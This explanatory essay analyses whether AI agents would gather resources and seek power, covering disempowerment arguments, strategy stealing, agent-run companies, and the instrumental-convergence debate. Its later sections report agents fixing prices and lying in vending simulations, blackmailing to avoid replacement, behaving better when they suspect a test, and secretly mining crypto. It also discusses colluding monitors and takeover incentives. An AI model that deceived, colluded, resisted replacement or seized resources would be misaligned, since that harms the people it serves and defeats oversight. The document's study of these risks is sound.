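In large organisations, it is also often unclear whose wishes the AI agents should follow. Kulveit expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution rather than the person at its head. He argues that if US government systems served the state in general, officials would end up rubber-stamping the systems' decisions, whereas if they served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee the rubber-stamping and adjust the systems' goals.

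In one intermediate arrangement, a minister could direct a department's agents while courts and parliament kept the power to overrule the agents, much as they can overrule civil servants now. That would preserve human control only if judges and legislators could still understand what the agents were doing.

Davidson also tries to make the best case against his own view. In it, people keep legal ownership, but they can compete only by using agents that give them a tiny benefit and divert more than 99% of the value to the agents' own purposes. These agents don't seek power, and anyone who looks can see what is happening, but many people deny it.

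Davidson calls this scenario coherent but unlikely. He thinks powerful people would have strong reasons to stop it, and that reasonably well-aligned AI could help researchers align later systems better. He guesses that total human disempowerment with alignment solved is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He gives no calculation for this figure, so it is useful mainly as a ranking of the dangers.

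Most of this disagreement depends on how well agents would serve the owners. If the agents are loyal, Davidson has a good case that the people who own capital would keep control of it. Loyal agents would do much less for people who own nothing and can no longer earn a wage.

### How fast control could shift

Suppose that agents that have escaped their owners' control hold 10% of all resources, and people control the other 90%. If the escaped agents' resources grew by 7% a year and people's by 3%, the agents would hold half of the total after about 58 years. The ratio of their resources to people's would have to rise ninefold, and it would be multiplied by 1.07/1.03, or about 1.039, each year. If the agents' resources grew by 30% a year instead, they would reach half of the total in about nine years.

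For any starting share *s* below one half, growth rate *a* for the escaped resources and lower growth rate *b* for the rest, the time to reach half is

years = ln((1 − *s*)/*s*) / ln((1 + *a*)/(1 + *b*))

| Escaped share at the start | 4% growth against 3% | 7% against 3% | 30% against 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 476 years | 121 years | 20 years |
| 10% | 227 years | 58 years | 9 years |
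| 25% | 114 years | 29 years | 5 years |

The gap in growth rates matters more than the starting share. Agents that begin with 1% and grow at 30% reach a half share sooner than agents that begin with 25% and grow at 7%. The four-point gap in the middle column is close to the average gap between Sytsma's two imaginary economies, but those economies differed in whether they used agents at all, while in Davidson's world the owners have agents too.

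If the owners' agents invest as well as the escaped ones, the gap might disappear, and an escaped share of 10% would stay at 10%. But the owners would also have to reinvest as much of their returns. If everyone earns 7% a year but owners spend four percentage points of that on food, housing and holidays, their resources grow by only 3%, and the escaped agents' share still reaches half in 58 years.

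This affects Davidson's own proposal that the state give everyone some money, require them to invest it, and let them withdraw only the interest each year. Everyone would then have an income without annual redistribution. But if people withdrew all the interest, their capital wouldn't grow, and escaped agents reinvesting a 7% return would increase their share of capital from 10% to half in about 32 years.

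Taxes could narrow the gap again. A 57% tax on the escaped agents' gains would cut their growth from 7% to 3%. If they grew at 30%, it would take a 90% tax to cut their growth to 3%. The rates could be lower if people invested the revenue. But a government can tax only resources it can find and seize, and agents that have escaped their owners may also be able to evade taxes.

Even if people's resources and escaped agents' resources grew equally fast, people might lose their majority by giving resources away. If 2% of what people controlled passed to the agents each year, the agents' share would rise from 10% to half in about 29 years.

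People could lose their majority share of resources without becoming poorer. In the first example, the resources they control become about five and a half times larger over the 58 years, so they wouldn't see their living standards fall as a warning.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Davidson's argument is an example of a more general idea called strategy stealing, where "stealing" means copying. In some symmetrical games, moving first never puts a player at a disadvantage. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make a harmless move and then copy that strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applied this kind of reasoning to competition between people and AI.

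The assumption is that whatever a misaligned AI could do to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could gain a similar amount of *flexible influence* by doing something equivalent. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for. In the example above, escaped agents hold 10 units of resources and people hold 90. If the people split into nine groups with 10 units each, and each group competes as well as the agents do, all ten parties should end up with equal influence, so people would keep 90% of it.

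For people to keep real control, they need AI that serves them about as well as a misaligned AI serves itself. A unit of resources must also give every party about the same influence. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's alignment proposals, adds that flexible influence must be enough to get people what they really want, and it might not be if some decisions can't wait. If these conditions are too hard to meet, Dai suggests trying instead to prevent misaligned AI from arising, perhaps through agreements between governments.

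Christiano acknowledges several ways the assumption could fail. For example, people may care less than a misaligned AI about the distant future, and so use fewer resources to influence it. If they used only 45 of their 90 units for this, the AI's 10 units would be 18% of the resources used to influence the distant future, instead of 10%. Christiano says this gives the AI a one-time advantage but doesn't change how the competition works afterwards. Dai replies that even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the future's potential value.

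Christiano is particularly concerned that people might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. This is worse than declining to compete because it adds to the misaligned AI's resources, as in the example where 2% changes hands each year. It could happen even after researchers learn how to align AI, since many people might not bother to use their methods.

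Dai also doubts that people could copy a strategy too complex or subtle for them to understand. An AI that accepts its user's corrections will also accept mistaken ones, so it may lose to an AI that relies on its own judgement. Christiano responds that the owner can give the AI broad instructions. The owner would tell it to make money and ensure that the owner stays in control of the resulting company and its profits, rather than telling it to start a car company. The AI would then choose how to do this, using everything a misaligned rival knows about which resources are useful.

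Most owners would then be like investors who can't follow their fund's trades. They would no longer need to understand the strategy, but they would need to know whether they still controlled the profits. An agent that wanted to keep the profits would have a strong incentive to tell them they did.

The assumption also holds less well for collective decisions. Davidson imagines a small minority of clear-sighted people who own less than 1% of the world's wealth. They could keep their share by copying the best investment strategies, but if the future depended on a vote, they would lose the vote because copying strategies wouldn't give them a majority.

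### Companies run by agents

Grace points out that the usual argument for AI catastrophe would also apply to corporations, which pursue goals and seek power. Nobody knows how to give corporations exactly the right goals, yet people mostly keep the problems they cause under control. Grace considers the reply that people can rein in corporations partly because they consist of people. Employees can refuse an order or report a crime, a protection that a company with no human staff would lack.

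Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, nevertheless propose a legal form for such companies, the *algorithmic corporation* or *A-corp*. They propose it because agents copy themselves, work in swarms and vanish, so after an accident nobody may be able to tell which AI did what, or for whom. An A-corp could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Identifiable people would own it, and AI systems would run it.

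The owner would give an AI manager a secret digital key, and the manager could issue narrower permissions to other agents. One agent might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. Banks and suppliers would check these permissions against a public registry. Anything an agent did with a valid permission would count as the company's own act, so the company couldn't avoid liability by blaming the agent.

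Arbel and colleagues think this would give the law leverage over agents, an argument they call the *resource constraint thesis*. An agent's need for resources gives it something to lose, as well as the motive to take more that usually worries researchers. Without computing power, it can't run at all. If a court confiscates a company's assets after a fraud, the agents that run the company can do less towards whatever goal they have. They would therefore have a reason to obey the law even if they didn't care about it. They would also have a reason to be careful about which other agents they trusted, because companies that trusted the wrong ones would tend to run out of money.

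How much leverage the threat of confiscation gives depends on how much the company could lose. Suppose an agent would gain 100 from a fraud and the company has a 10% chance of getting caught. The threat deters the fraud only if the company has more than 1,000 to lose. If it has assets of 200, its expected loss is only 20, so the fraud is still profitable. A larger company has more to lose, but it can also spend more on hiding its assets, moving them abroad or resisting enforcement.

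An agent could try to get around the system by secretly copying itself elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues expect such a copy to have trouble buying computing power, because sellers would prefer customers they could take to court. But they concede that some sellers would rather not know who is buying, so they think the law should eventually require agents that deal with the public to act through registered companies, and require businesses to check that they do. They also expect law-abiding A-corps to help stop rogue ones, because trade and legal order benefit them.

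The owner has leverage too, and could take out all the company's assets as dividends and close it. But that would end the profits, and a manager with full access to the key could spend the assets first. Arbel and colleagues suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might instead let its agents use some of the assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary. That might keep the agents cooperative, but it would also steadily transfer resources to them.

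Critics could object that A-corps would speed up the gradual disempowerment of humanity. Arbel and colleagues reply that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and that without A-corps they might go mainly to a few AI companies. People could also tax A-corps, share out the money, and vote to keep them out of critical industries. This reply depends on governments continuing to respond to voters who no longer do much of the work, and Kulveit and his co-authors doubt that governments would.

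### What the law allows

Lawyers distinguish natural persons, who are human beings, from juristic persons such as companies. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) note in *The Rights Monster* that the idea of a juristic person is traditionally traced to a 1250 commentary by Pope Innocent IV, which gave monasteries certain rights while stressing that they had no soul. An A-corp would be a juristic person, so it wouldn't need to be conscious or to deserve rights for its own sake.

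US states are moving in different directions. Hoel and Aguirre report that at least four explicitly prohibit AI personhood. In Kentucky, state representative Adrielle Camuel has proposed a law confirming that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it as a shield from criminal liability (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Delaware requires corporate directors to be natural persons, but Hoel and Aguirre report that it is also exploring a new entity, similar to a limited liability company, that an AI agent could run by itself. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that make their decisions through a consensus algorithm. Arbel and colleagues consider these organisations a modest conceptual step away from an A-corp.

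Hoel and Aguirre oppose companies run only by machines. They argue that almost any rights for AI would lead to more rights and eventually disempower people. They want the law to keep every AI system under a natural person's control, require it to be registered, and ensure that a court can read its decisions. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has gone further and called for bans on businesses run by algorithms. He thinks such businesses would be useful mainly for crime. Arbel and colleagues also want registration, but they think banning agent-run companies would make the agents harder to trace.

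A ban on AI personhood stops an agent from owning property, which blocks one route to power, but the agent could still direct property that belongs to someone else. The executive who approves every proposal is a natural person and could lawfully sit on a Delaware board. A rule requiring human control would have to define control so that this executive doesn't qualify, for instance by testing whether directors reject bad proposals that an auditor has planted.

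## When an agent's own goals would lead it to misuse resources

If an agent wants what its owner wants, the owner may not be harmed by losing the ability to overrule it. Agents' own goals lead to bad ends only if they differ from people's goals enough to matter. To do great harm, an agent that lacks the resources for it would also have to want more resources and expect to do better by taking them than by following its instructions.

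### How far apart the goals would have to be

Few agents will have exactly the goals that people would choose for them, but a misaligned agent is not necessarily dangerous. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of a harmless agent that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the case for catastrophic power-seeking, also describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough to threaten humanity.

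Suppose a well-aligned agent would value humanity's loss of control at −1,000. An agent with *catastrophic underweighting* values it at, say, −10, and would accept it in exchange for anything worth more than 10. In *rapid swamping*, the agent values the loss at −1,000 but values something else so highly that an achievable amount outweighs it. For example, if it valued each theorem it proved at 1 and could prove 5,000 theorems by taking over the world's computers, it would take over the computers.

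Developers could create such agents by accident. One way is *reward misspecification*, which means rewarding an agent for something that only roughly matches what its developers want. Researchers once rewarded an agent in a simulated garden for seeing few dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a far worse case, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours to test treatments on them.

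An agent can also acquire a bad goal through *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the reward is right but the agent learns a different goal that earned the same reward in training. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value the keys too. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. A better reward wouldn't have helped, though more varied training might have.

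Thorstad thinks these cases are poor guides to advanced AI because the agents were so simple. Language models learn from text on nearly every subject, including morality, and can infer what an instruction leaves unstated. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer sooner, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That is good evidence against Russell's literal-minded machine. It is weaker evidence about an agent that understands what people want but has other goals, because such an agent could give the same answer. Thorstad accepts that misaligned goals may be hard to detect, partly because an agent with such goals may have reason to hide them.

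### Whether human values are fragile

Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, so that a goal missing one part of it could produce a future that people would find worthless. For example, an agent with every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with repetitions of one otherwise perfect moment.

Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks wrong. But AI systems that learn from photographs hardly ever leave off the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might leave it off, just as someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. An agent that learned values from vast numbers of examples would be more likely to get many things slightly wrong than to leave one out, and Grace doesn't know of a slight error that would be disastrous.

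One possible answer is that slight errors matter more when an agent searches hard for the best plan. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 ordinary plans, which it correctly scores between 0 and 10, and one bizarre plan, which it scores at 11 but is worth −50. An agent that chose at random would pick the bizarre plan about once in a thousand times, while one that always takes the highest score would pick it every time. Grace's reply therefore works better for agents that act much as people would, such as weak pseudo-agents, than for agents that search widely for unusual plans.

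Grace also points out that people's values differ, probably even after long reflection. If an AI's values fell within the human range, a future it shaped would be no worse on average than one shaped by some other person. Incentives widen the range of acceptable values, since even very bad people seldom find it worthwhile to do something terrible. Grace expects incentives to widen it less for more capable agents. The argument fails for an agent that only pretends to have the intended goals so that people will release it, because its real goals could be almost anything.

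Even an agent with bad goals has little reason to gather resources if it cares only about the near future. Someone trying to win a timed chess game shouldn't stop to earn money for lessons. If an agent values each year's results 10% less than the previous year's, a result worth 100 in ten years is worth about 35 to it today. If it values them 50% less, the same result is worth about 0.1 today, and a ten-year plan to amass power would be pointless.

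Grace doubts there is much demand for agents with very distant goals. Carlsmith, in a later essay series, *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, agrees that buyers have little use for unlimited time horizons. But some jobs, such as growing a company over five years or managing a retirement portfolio, need fairly long ones. Training might also produce longer horizons than anyone intended.

### Whether agents would seek more than they were given

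Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, the best-known advocates of instrumental convergence, expected agents of many kinds to want survival, better thinking and more resources. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined an agent that turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

Bostrom and Omohundro also expected agents to protect their current goals from change. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this, arguing that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. That objection doesn't apply to the prediction that agents would try to survive and acquire resources.

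*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical version of the thesis. The agents it models move between states, earn a reward in each one, and always act to earn the most. Suppose, for example, that a robot can either switch itself off or enter a corridor that leads to a kitchen and a garden, then stay in one of them permanently. The three final states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and only the final state's reward matters. Switching off is best in two of the six possible orders, and entering the corridor is best in the other four. If the corridor led to 99 rooms, switching off would be best in only 1% of orders.

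Turner and colleagues define a state's power as how well an agent could do from that state, averaged over many possible rewards. If each final state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the robot averages 1/2 when it is off, because it has no choice left. In the corridor it averages 2/3, because it can take the better of two rewards. By this definition, entering the corridor counts as seeking power.

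The general theorem considers every way of shuffling any given set of rewards among the states. Suppose one choice leads to a larger set of lasting outcomes than another, and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. Then, for an agent that cares about its long-run average reward, at least as many shuffles favour the larger set as the smaller one. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so agents will tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, most possible rewards favour staying alive, even though most look nothing like the game's own scoring.

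The theorem covers only agents that act perfectly in finite environments they can see in full. Turner and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They also give an example in which the path with more power is a detour for most rewards and the best path for only a third. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the results to many kinds of agent that don't act perfectly.

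### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophic power-seeking needs the last of these three claims, and that its supporters mostly defend the first:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
2. Many different agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

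The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because agents can care about several things at once. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because fairness, the law and other people's welfare matter too. The third claim doesn't follow from the second either. Most people work for money, but few rob banks, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. Thorstad suspects that most people wouldn't want to rule the world even if they could.

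The theorem doesn't close these gaps. An agent might avoid shutdown to keep saving whales, so avoiding shutdown isn't the same as trying to overpower people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, but they don't prove it. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that overpowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since the agent would have fewer others to deal with.

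Counting possible rewards can also give odd results. Suppose that engineers replace the robot's off state with a "Dreamland" of 100 connected states, in which it harmlessly counts sheep and from which it can never return. Dreamland then contains 100 of the 102 final states, so about 98% of shuffles favour going there. If counting rewards is a good guide to behaviour, engineers could easily make agents harmless by adding a Dreamland. But it may be a poor guide, perhaps because a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, and in that case it gives little reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

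Finally, Thorstad argues that we can't learn what any actual agent wants by shuffling rewards. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of shuffles that favour crime without making Thorstad any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, training is imperfect, but it doesn't produce goals at random.

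### Replies to the objection

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of convergence, treating power as the ability to influence how likely different outcomes are. If more money or computing power would help an agent whatever its goals, nearly any agent would prefer to have it.

But most choices involve trade-offs, so which option is more useful depends on the agent's goals. For example, an agent might have two options and ten possible outcomes. The first option lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it give any one outcome a 25% chance, leaving the rest at about 8% each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first option, because it can avoid that outcome for certain. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, because it gives that outcome a 25% chance instead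 of 11%.

Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty, would help an agent achieve almost any goal. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence is a better guide to the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining such power than to that of agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for it. Tarsney doesn't claim that real agents' goals will be random, and allows that some agents might be averse to seeking power. But Tarsney thinks a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

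Thorstad's third claim may also be stronger than necessary, because it concerns a wide range of agents. A single kind of agent could be enough if it could take over alone. If developers released 1,000 kinds, each with an independent 0.5% chance of having such ambitions, the chance that at least one had them would be over 99%. Similar training would make the chances less independent, which would lower that figure but make it more likely that many kinds shared the same ambitions. An ambitious agent would still have to overcome everyone else, including the other agents.

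In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) come closer to Thorstad's position. They expect an agent with a distant goal to want robust plans, which still work when circumstances change. A traveller with money for a taxi can reach the airport even if the bus breaks down. The danger to humanity comes from control over resources that people need, and a robust plan may not require such control. An agent that wanted 100,000 followers on Twitter could take over the world and force people to follow it, but it could also get very good at writing scathing tweets.

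An agent would find taking over more attractive if it saw people as a threat to its survival or needed large amounts of a raw material that people also need. Levinstein and Rushing personally estimate a 25% chance that an advanced system would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

Another reply, in *The Veto Variable* (2026), avoids counting goals by treating people's power to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal. But the paper concedes that we can't predict an agent's behavior from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. An agent might mind being overruled only slightly. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) similarly concludes that the recent critiques don't refute the safety concern but change what its supporters need to show with evidence.

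### Whether taking more would pay

Carlsmith thinks that his own earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. An agent may have some reason to seek power and stronger reasons not to. His essay sets out three groups of conditions for power-seeking, which he calls "rogue" behaviour:

- **Agency.** The agent can make plans, its plans drive what it does, it sticks to them long enough to carry them out, and it considers rogue plans among the others.
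- **Motivation.** It cares about outcomes in the world, and over a long enough period to gain power and then use it.
- **Incentives.** Taking everything into account, it prefers its best rogue option to its best permitted one.

Carlsmith thinks existing agents meet many of the agency and motivation conditions, at least weakly, and expects developers to keep building agents that meet them or come close. He is much less sure about incentives.

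His example is an employee who could steal by hacking into the company's payment system. The decision depends on how much the employee wants the money, how they feel about stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, how likely they are to succeed, and how happy they are with their job and salary. An agent's choice has the same parts. Let *S* be the value it places on success, *F* the value of failure, *C* the cost of the attempt, including any reluctance to do what it involves, *N* the value of the best permitted option, and *p* the chance of success. The attempt pays when

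*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *C* > *N*

Suppose that success is worth 100 to the agent, failure is worth 0, and making the attempt subtracts 5 either way. If the best permitted option is worth 70, the attempt is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 75%. If the best permitted option is worth 20, that threshold falls to 25%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Chance of success needed if the permitted option is worth 70 | If it is worth 20 |
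| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 75% | 25% |
| Failure is worth −100 | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| The attempt costs 40, because the agent hates deceiving people | Never pays | 60% |
| Success is worth only 60 | Never pays | About 42% |

People can therefore make an agent safer without giving it perfect goals. Carlsmith distinguishes *motivation control*, which shapes what an agent wants, from *option control*, which shapes what it can do. Training an agent to hate deception raises *C*, and better computer security lowers *p*. Letting the agent have more of what it wants within the rules raises *N*, and the salaries that Arbel and colleagues suggest might do this. Societies combine similar methods to prevent crime, making it difficult and teaching children that it is wrong.

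The agent's decision depends on how likely it believes success is. An agent that has a 10% chance of success but believes it has an 80% chance would make the attempt in the first row of the table, even with a permitted option worth 70. It would probably fail, but it could do a lot of damage first.

### When winning would be easy

The classic arguments for AI risk often assume a single AI with a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let it take over the world. If the AI is also 99% sure of winning, the consequences of failure hardly matter to it. It would probably also have many ways to take over, and could choose one that avoided the things it disliked doing. If its dislike of the methods then lowered the value of the attempt by 1 instead of 5, the attempt would be worth 98 to it, and it would hold back only if the permitted option were worth at least as much.

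This partly answers Thorstad's point about degree. An agent that could take over so easily would need only a slight preference for power, not a strong desire for it. But an agent with Thorstad's scruples would still refuse, because it would object to the result as well as the method. An agent that cared about people keeping control wouldn't value success at 100.

Carlsmith thinks such an advantage is disturbingly plausible if AI improves very rapidly, but far from certain. Many slightly weaker AI systems would already exist, and people could use them to strengthen security and monitor the newest one. That protection depends on the weaker systems staying loyal, and several AIs might be able to take over together even if none could alone.

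In *coordinated* power-seeking, agents help one another. For example, a monitoring AI might recognise that another AI is stealing resources and approve it anyway. Agents with different goals would have to divide what they gained. If ten agents split a guaranteed gain of 100 equally and each lost 5 by taking part, each would net only 5 and would do better with a permitted option worth 20. If only two agents took part, each would net 45 and they would go ahead. Copies of one model might not need to divide anything if they all wanted the same outcome, though each copy might instead want power for itself.

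In *uncoordinated* power-seeking, agents go rogue separately. One company's AI might escape human control, and when people turned to a second company's AI for help, it might escape too. If losing control required five independent failures, each with a 10% chance, the risk would be 1 in 100,000. But companies train their systems in similar ways, so one flaw could cause all five failures.

Carlsmith expects that superintelligent agents would by default create a *global vulnerability condition*, in which people keep power only through some combination of restricting what AIs can do and AIs choosing not to seize it. He thinks people might well avoid giving any single AI a decisive advantage, but would find it much harder to avoid being vulnerable to a group of AIs.

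### Whether agents would trade instead of fighting

Some critics argue that even agents with very different goals from ours would usually prefer trade and compromise. People have conflicting goals too, but mostly get food and housing by buying them. Fighting is risky and destroys things that both sides want. Capable agents could become rich through lawful work and investment, and would then benefit from secure property rights. They might also worry that if they robbed people who had become obsolete, newer AIs would one day rob them. Levinstein and Rushing add that an AI without a body might want people around so that it could trade with them for physical work.

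Suppose that agents control 60 of the world's 100 units of resources, people control 40, and a fight would destroy 30. With an 80% chance of winning the remaining 70, the agents would expect to get 56, so they would do better not to fight. With a 95% chance, they would expect 66.5, which is more than they already have. But people would then expect only 3.5 from a fight, so both sides would do better with a deal in which people gave up 10 units and kept 30 than they would by fighting.

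The critics are therefore right that both sides can have reason to avoid a fight, but the terms of a deal depend on each side's chance of winning. If a fight would destroy only 5 of 100 units and the agents had a 99% chance of winning the rest, they would expect to get about 94 by fighting. They would then prefer a deal only if it left people with at most about 6 units.

The deal would also have to last. Once people had given up 10 units, the agents would be stronger and could demand more. An agent might obey the law only until it could safely break it. Someone would need both the ability and a reason to punish agents that broke the deal.

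Other agents might help enforce the law, as Arbel and colleagues expect, but they could also agree to respect one another's property and divide up everyone else's. This would be harder if the same laws and records protected both people's and agents' property, so that agents couldn't weaken people's rights without endangering their own. People would also be in a better position if agents still needed something from them, or cared about them at least a little.

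Even slight concern for people among agents could make a large difference to how people lived. If the economy grew a hundredfold and agents left people 5% of it, people would have five times as much as the whole world has today. But they would depend on the agents' goodwill to keep it.

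## What agents have done with resources in tests and in use

Researchers have given agents shops to run and confidential emails to read, and recorded what the agents did. In a few other cases, agents took computing power or access that nobody had meant to give them.

### Running small businesses

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent called Claudius, running on the company's model Claude, managed a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. It passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online. Staff also talked it into selling tungsten cubes for very little, and the first phase lost money, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. But Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for help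 making harmful substances.

For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models and better tools, including software for keeping track of customers. It also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *Project Vend 2*, a copy of Anthropic's account, adds that Seymour Cash cut discounts by 80% but approved eight times as many requests for refunds or credit as it refused. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that nobody can say which of the changes helped, because they were made together. The Decoder reports that customers could still manipulate the agent and that it still ran into legal problems.

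Most of these failures came from poor judgement and too much generosity, and the sums were small. Andon Labs, which restocked the shop, runs similar machines elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines and six models, with just over $14,000 in total sales. In April 2026 the company opened a shop in San Francisco with an AI manager, a $100,000 starting budget and a three-year lease.

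Simulations let agents run a business for longer without risking real money. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Each model's score is its average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,017.59, beating the previous record of $5,478.16 set by Google's Gemini 3 (Claude World, *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench*, 2026).

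Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of Vending-Bench, puts several agents' vending machines in the same place. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel there, which raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later.

Later Claude models have not steadily improved or worsened:

| Model | What Andon Labs found |
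| --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | Fixed prices and misled competitors |
| Opus 4.8 | Joined fewer cartels than earlier models, with no deception found, but earned less |
| Fable 5 | Started price-fixing and lied to a supplier |
| Opus 5 | Broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, and finished with the most money |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the model as better aligned but worse at the job. Some of its lower earnings may reflect weaker abilities rather than greater honesty with suppliers, since Opus 4.8 also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a test of spatial reasoning that doesn't involve suppliers.

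In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the next model in the table falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supply so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. The plan is a small example of seeking power over others to make money. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

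In July 2026, Andon Labs had Opus 5 compete with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents could email one another under pseudonyms. They bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes.

A simple example shows why this was tempting. Suppose 300 customers each buy one bottle from the cheapest agent, and split evenly if prices are equal. At the agreed price, each agent sells 100 bottles and makes $65. By charging a cent less, Sol would sell all 300 and make $192, until its competitors responded. The incentives are the same as in the race between two firms, except that here customers gain when the agreement fails.

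Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also broke far more agreements than the other two models. It describes the $11,182 as profit, but a balance includes any money the business started with.

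The agents in the simulations were much more ruthless than Claudius in its first shop. They were mostly newer models, and they were competing for a score instead of serving people who worked nearby. We can't tell from the tests how much each difference mattered. The agents' lies would have benefited their principals and harmed suppliers, competitors and customers.

### Reading confidential email

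Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, tested what agents would do with information they could use to blackmail someone. Researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the agent learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

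The agents in these runs faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. Some models also misbehaved under only one of these conditions. Telling them not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail less common but didn't stop it. The researchers had deliberately left the agents few other ways to avoid being replaced, and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

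In the same experiment, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it wrote that it was in a test. Believing the situation was real may have caused the difference, but runs in which a model voices suspicion may also differ in other ways.

Later models are hard to judge by their test scores alone. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, rarely misbehaved in tests of this kind but often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals of being tested, it misbehaved more in some cases. Part of its improvement over earlier models may therefore have come from recognising the tests.

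OpenAI has since used tests that it built after a model's training, so the model is less likely to have learned the right answers. Some are "honeypots", which offer a model an apparent chance to misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It tells readers to weigh that absence against the failures that remain, signs that the model recognised tests, and the limits of OpenAI's monitoring.

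### The cryptocurrency case

In March 2026, Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* described an agent that "went rogue". Mining means running computer calculations that a digital currency rewards with new coins, so an agent that mines successfully turns computing power into money. The story came from a technical paper by an Alibaba-linked team building an agent called ROME. The team first published the paper in December 2025, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*.

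*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a case in which Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected a burst of suspicious traffic from the research team's training servers, some of it consistent with cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured system. But the alerts kept recurring at times when an agent was running code, and the agent's logs showed that it had started the actions that led to the traffic. Mining was not part of any task or needed to complete one. The agent had also opened a connection to an outside computer, which could have weakened the team's control.

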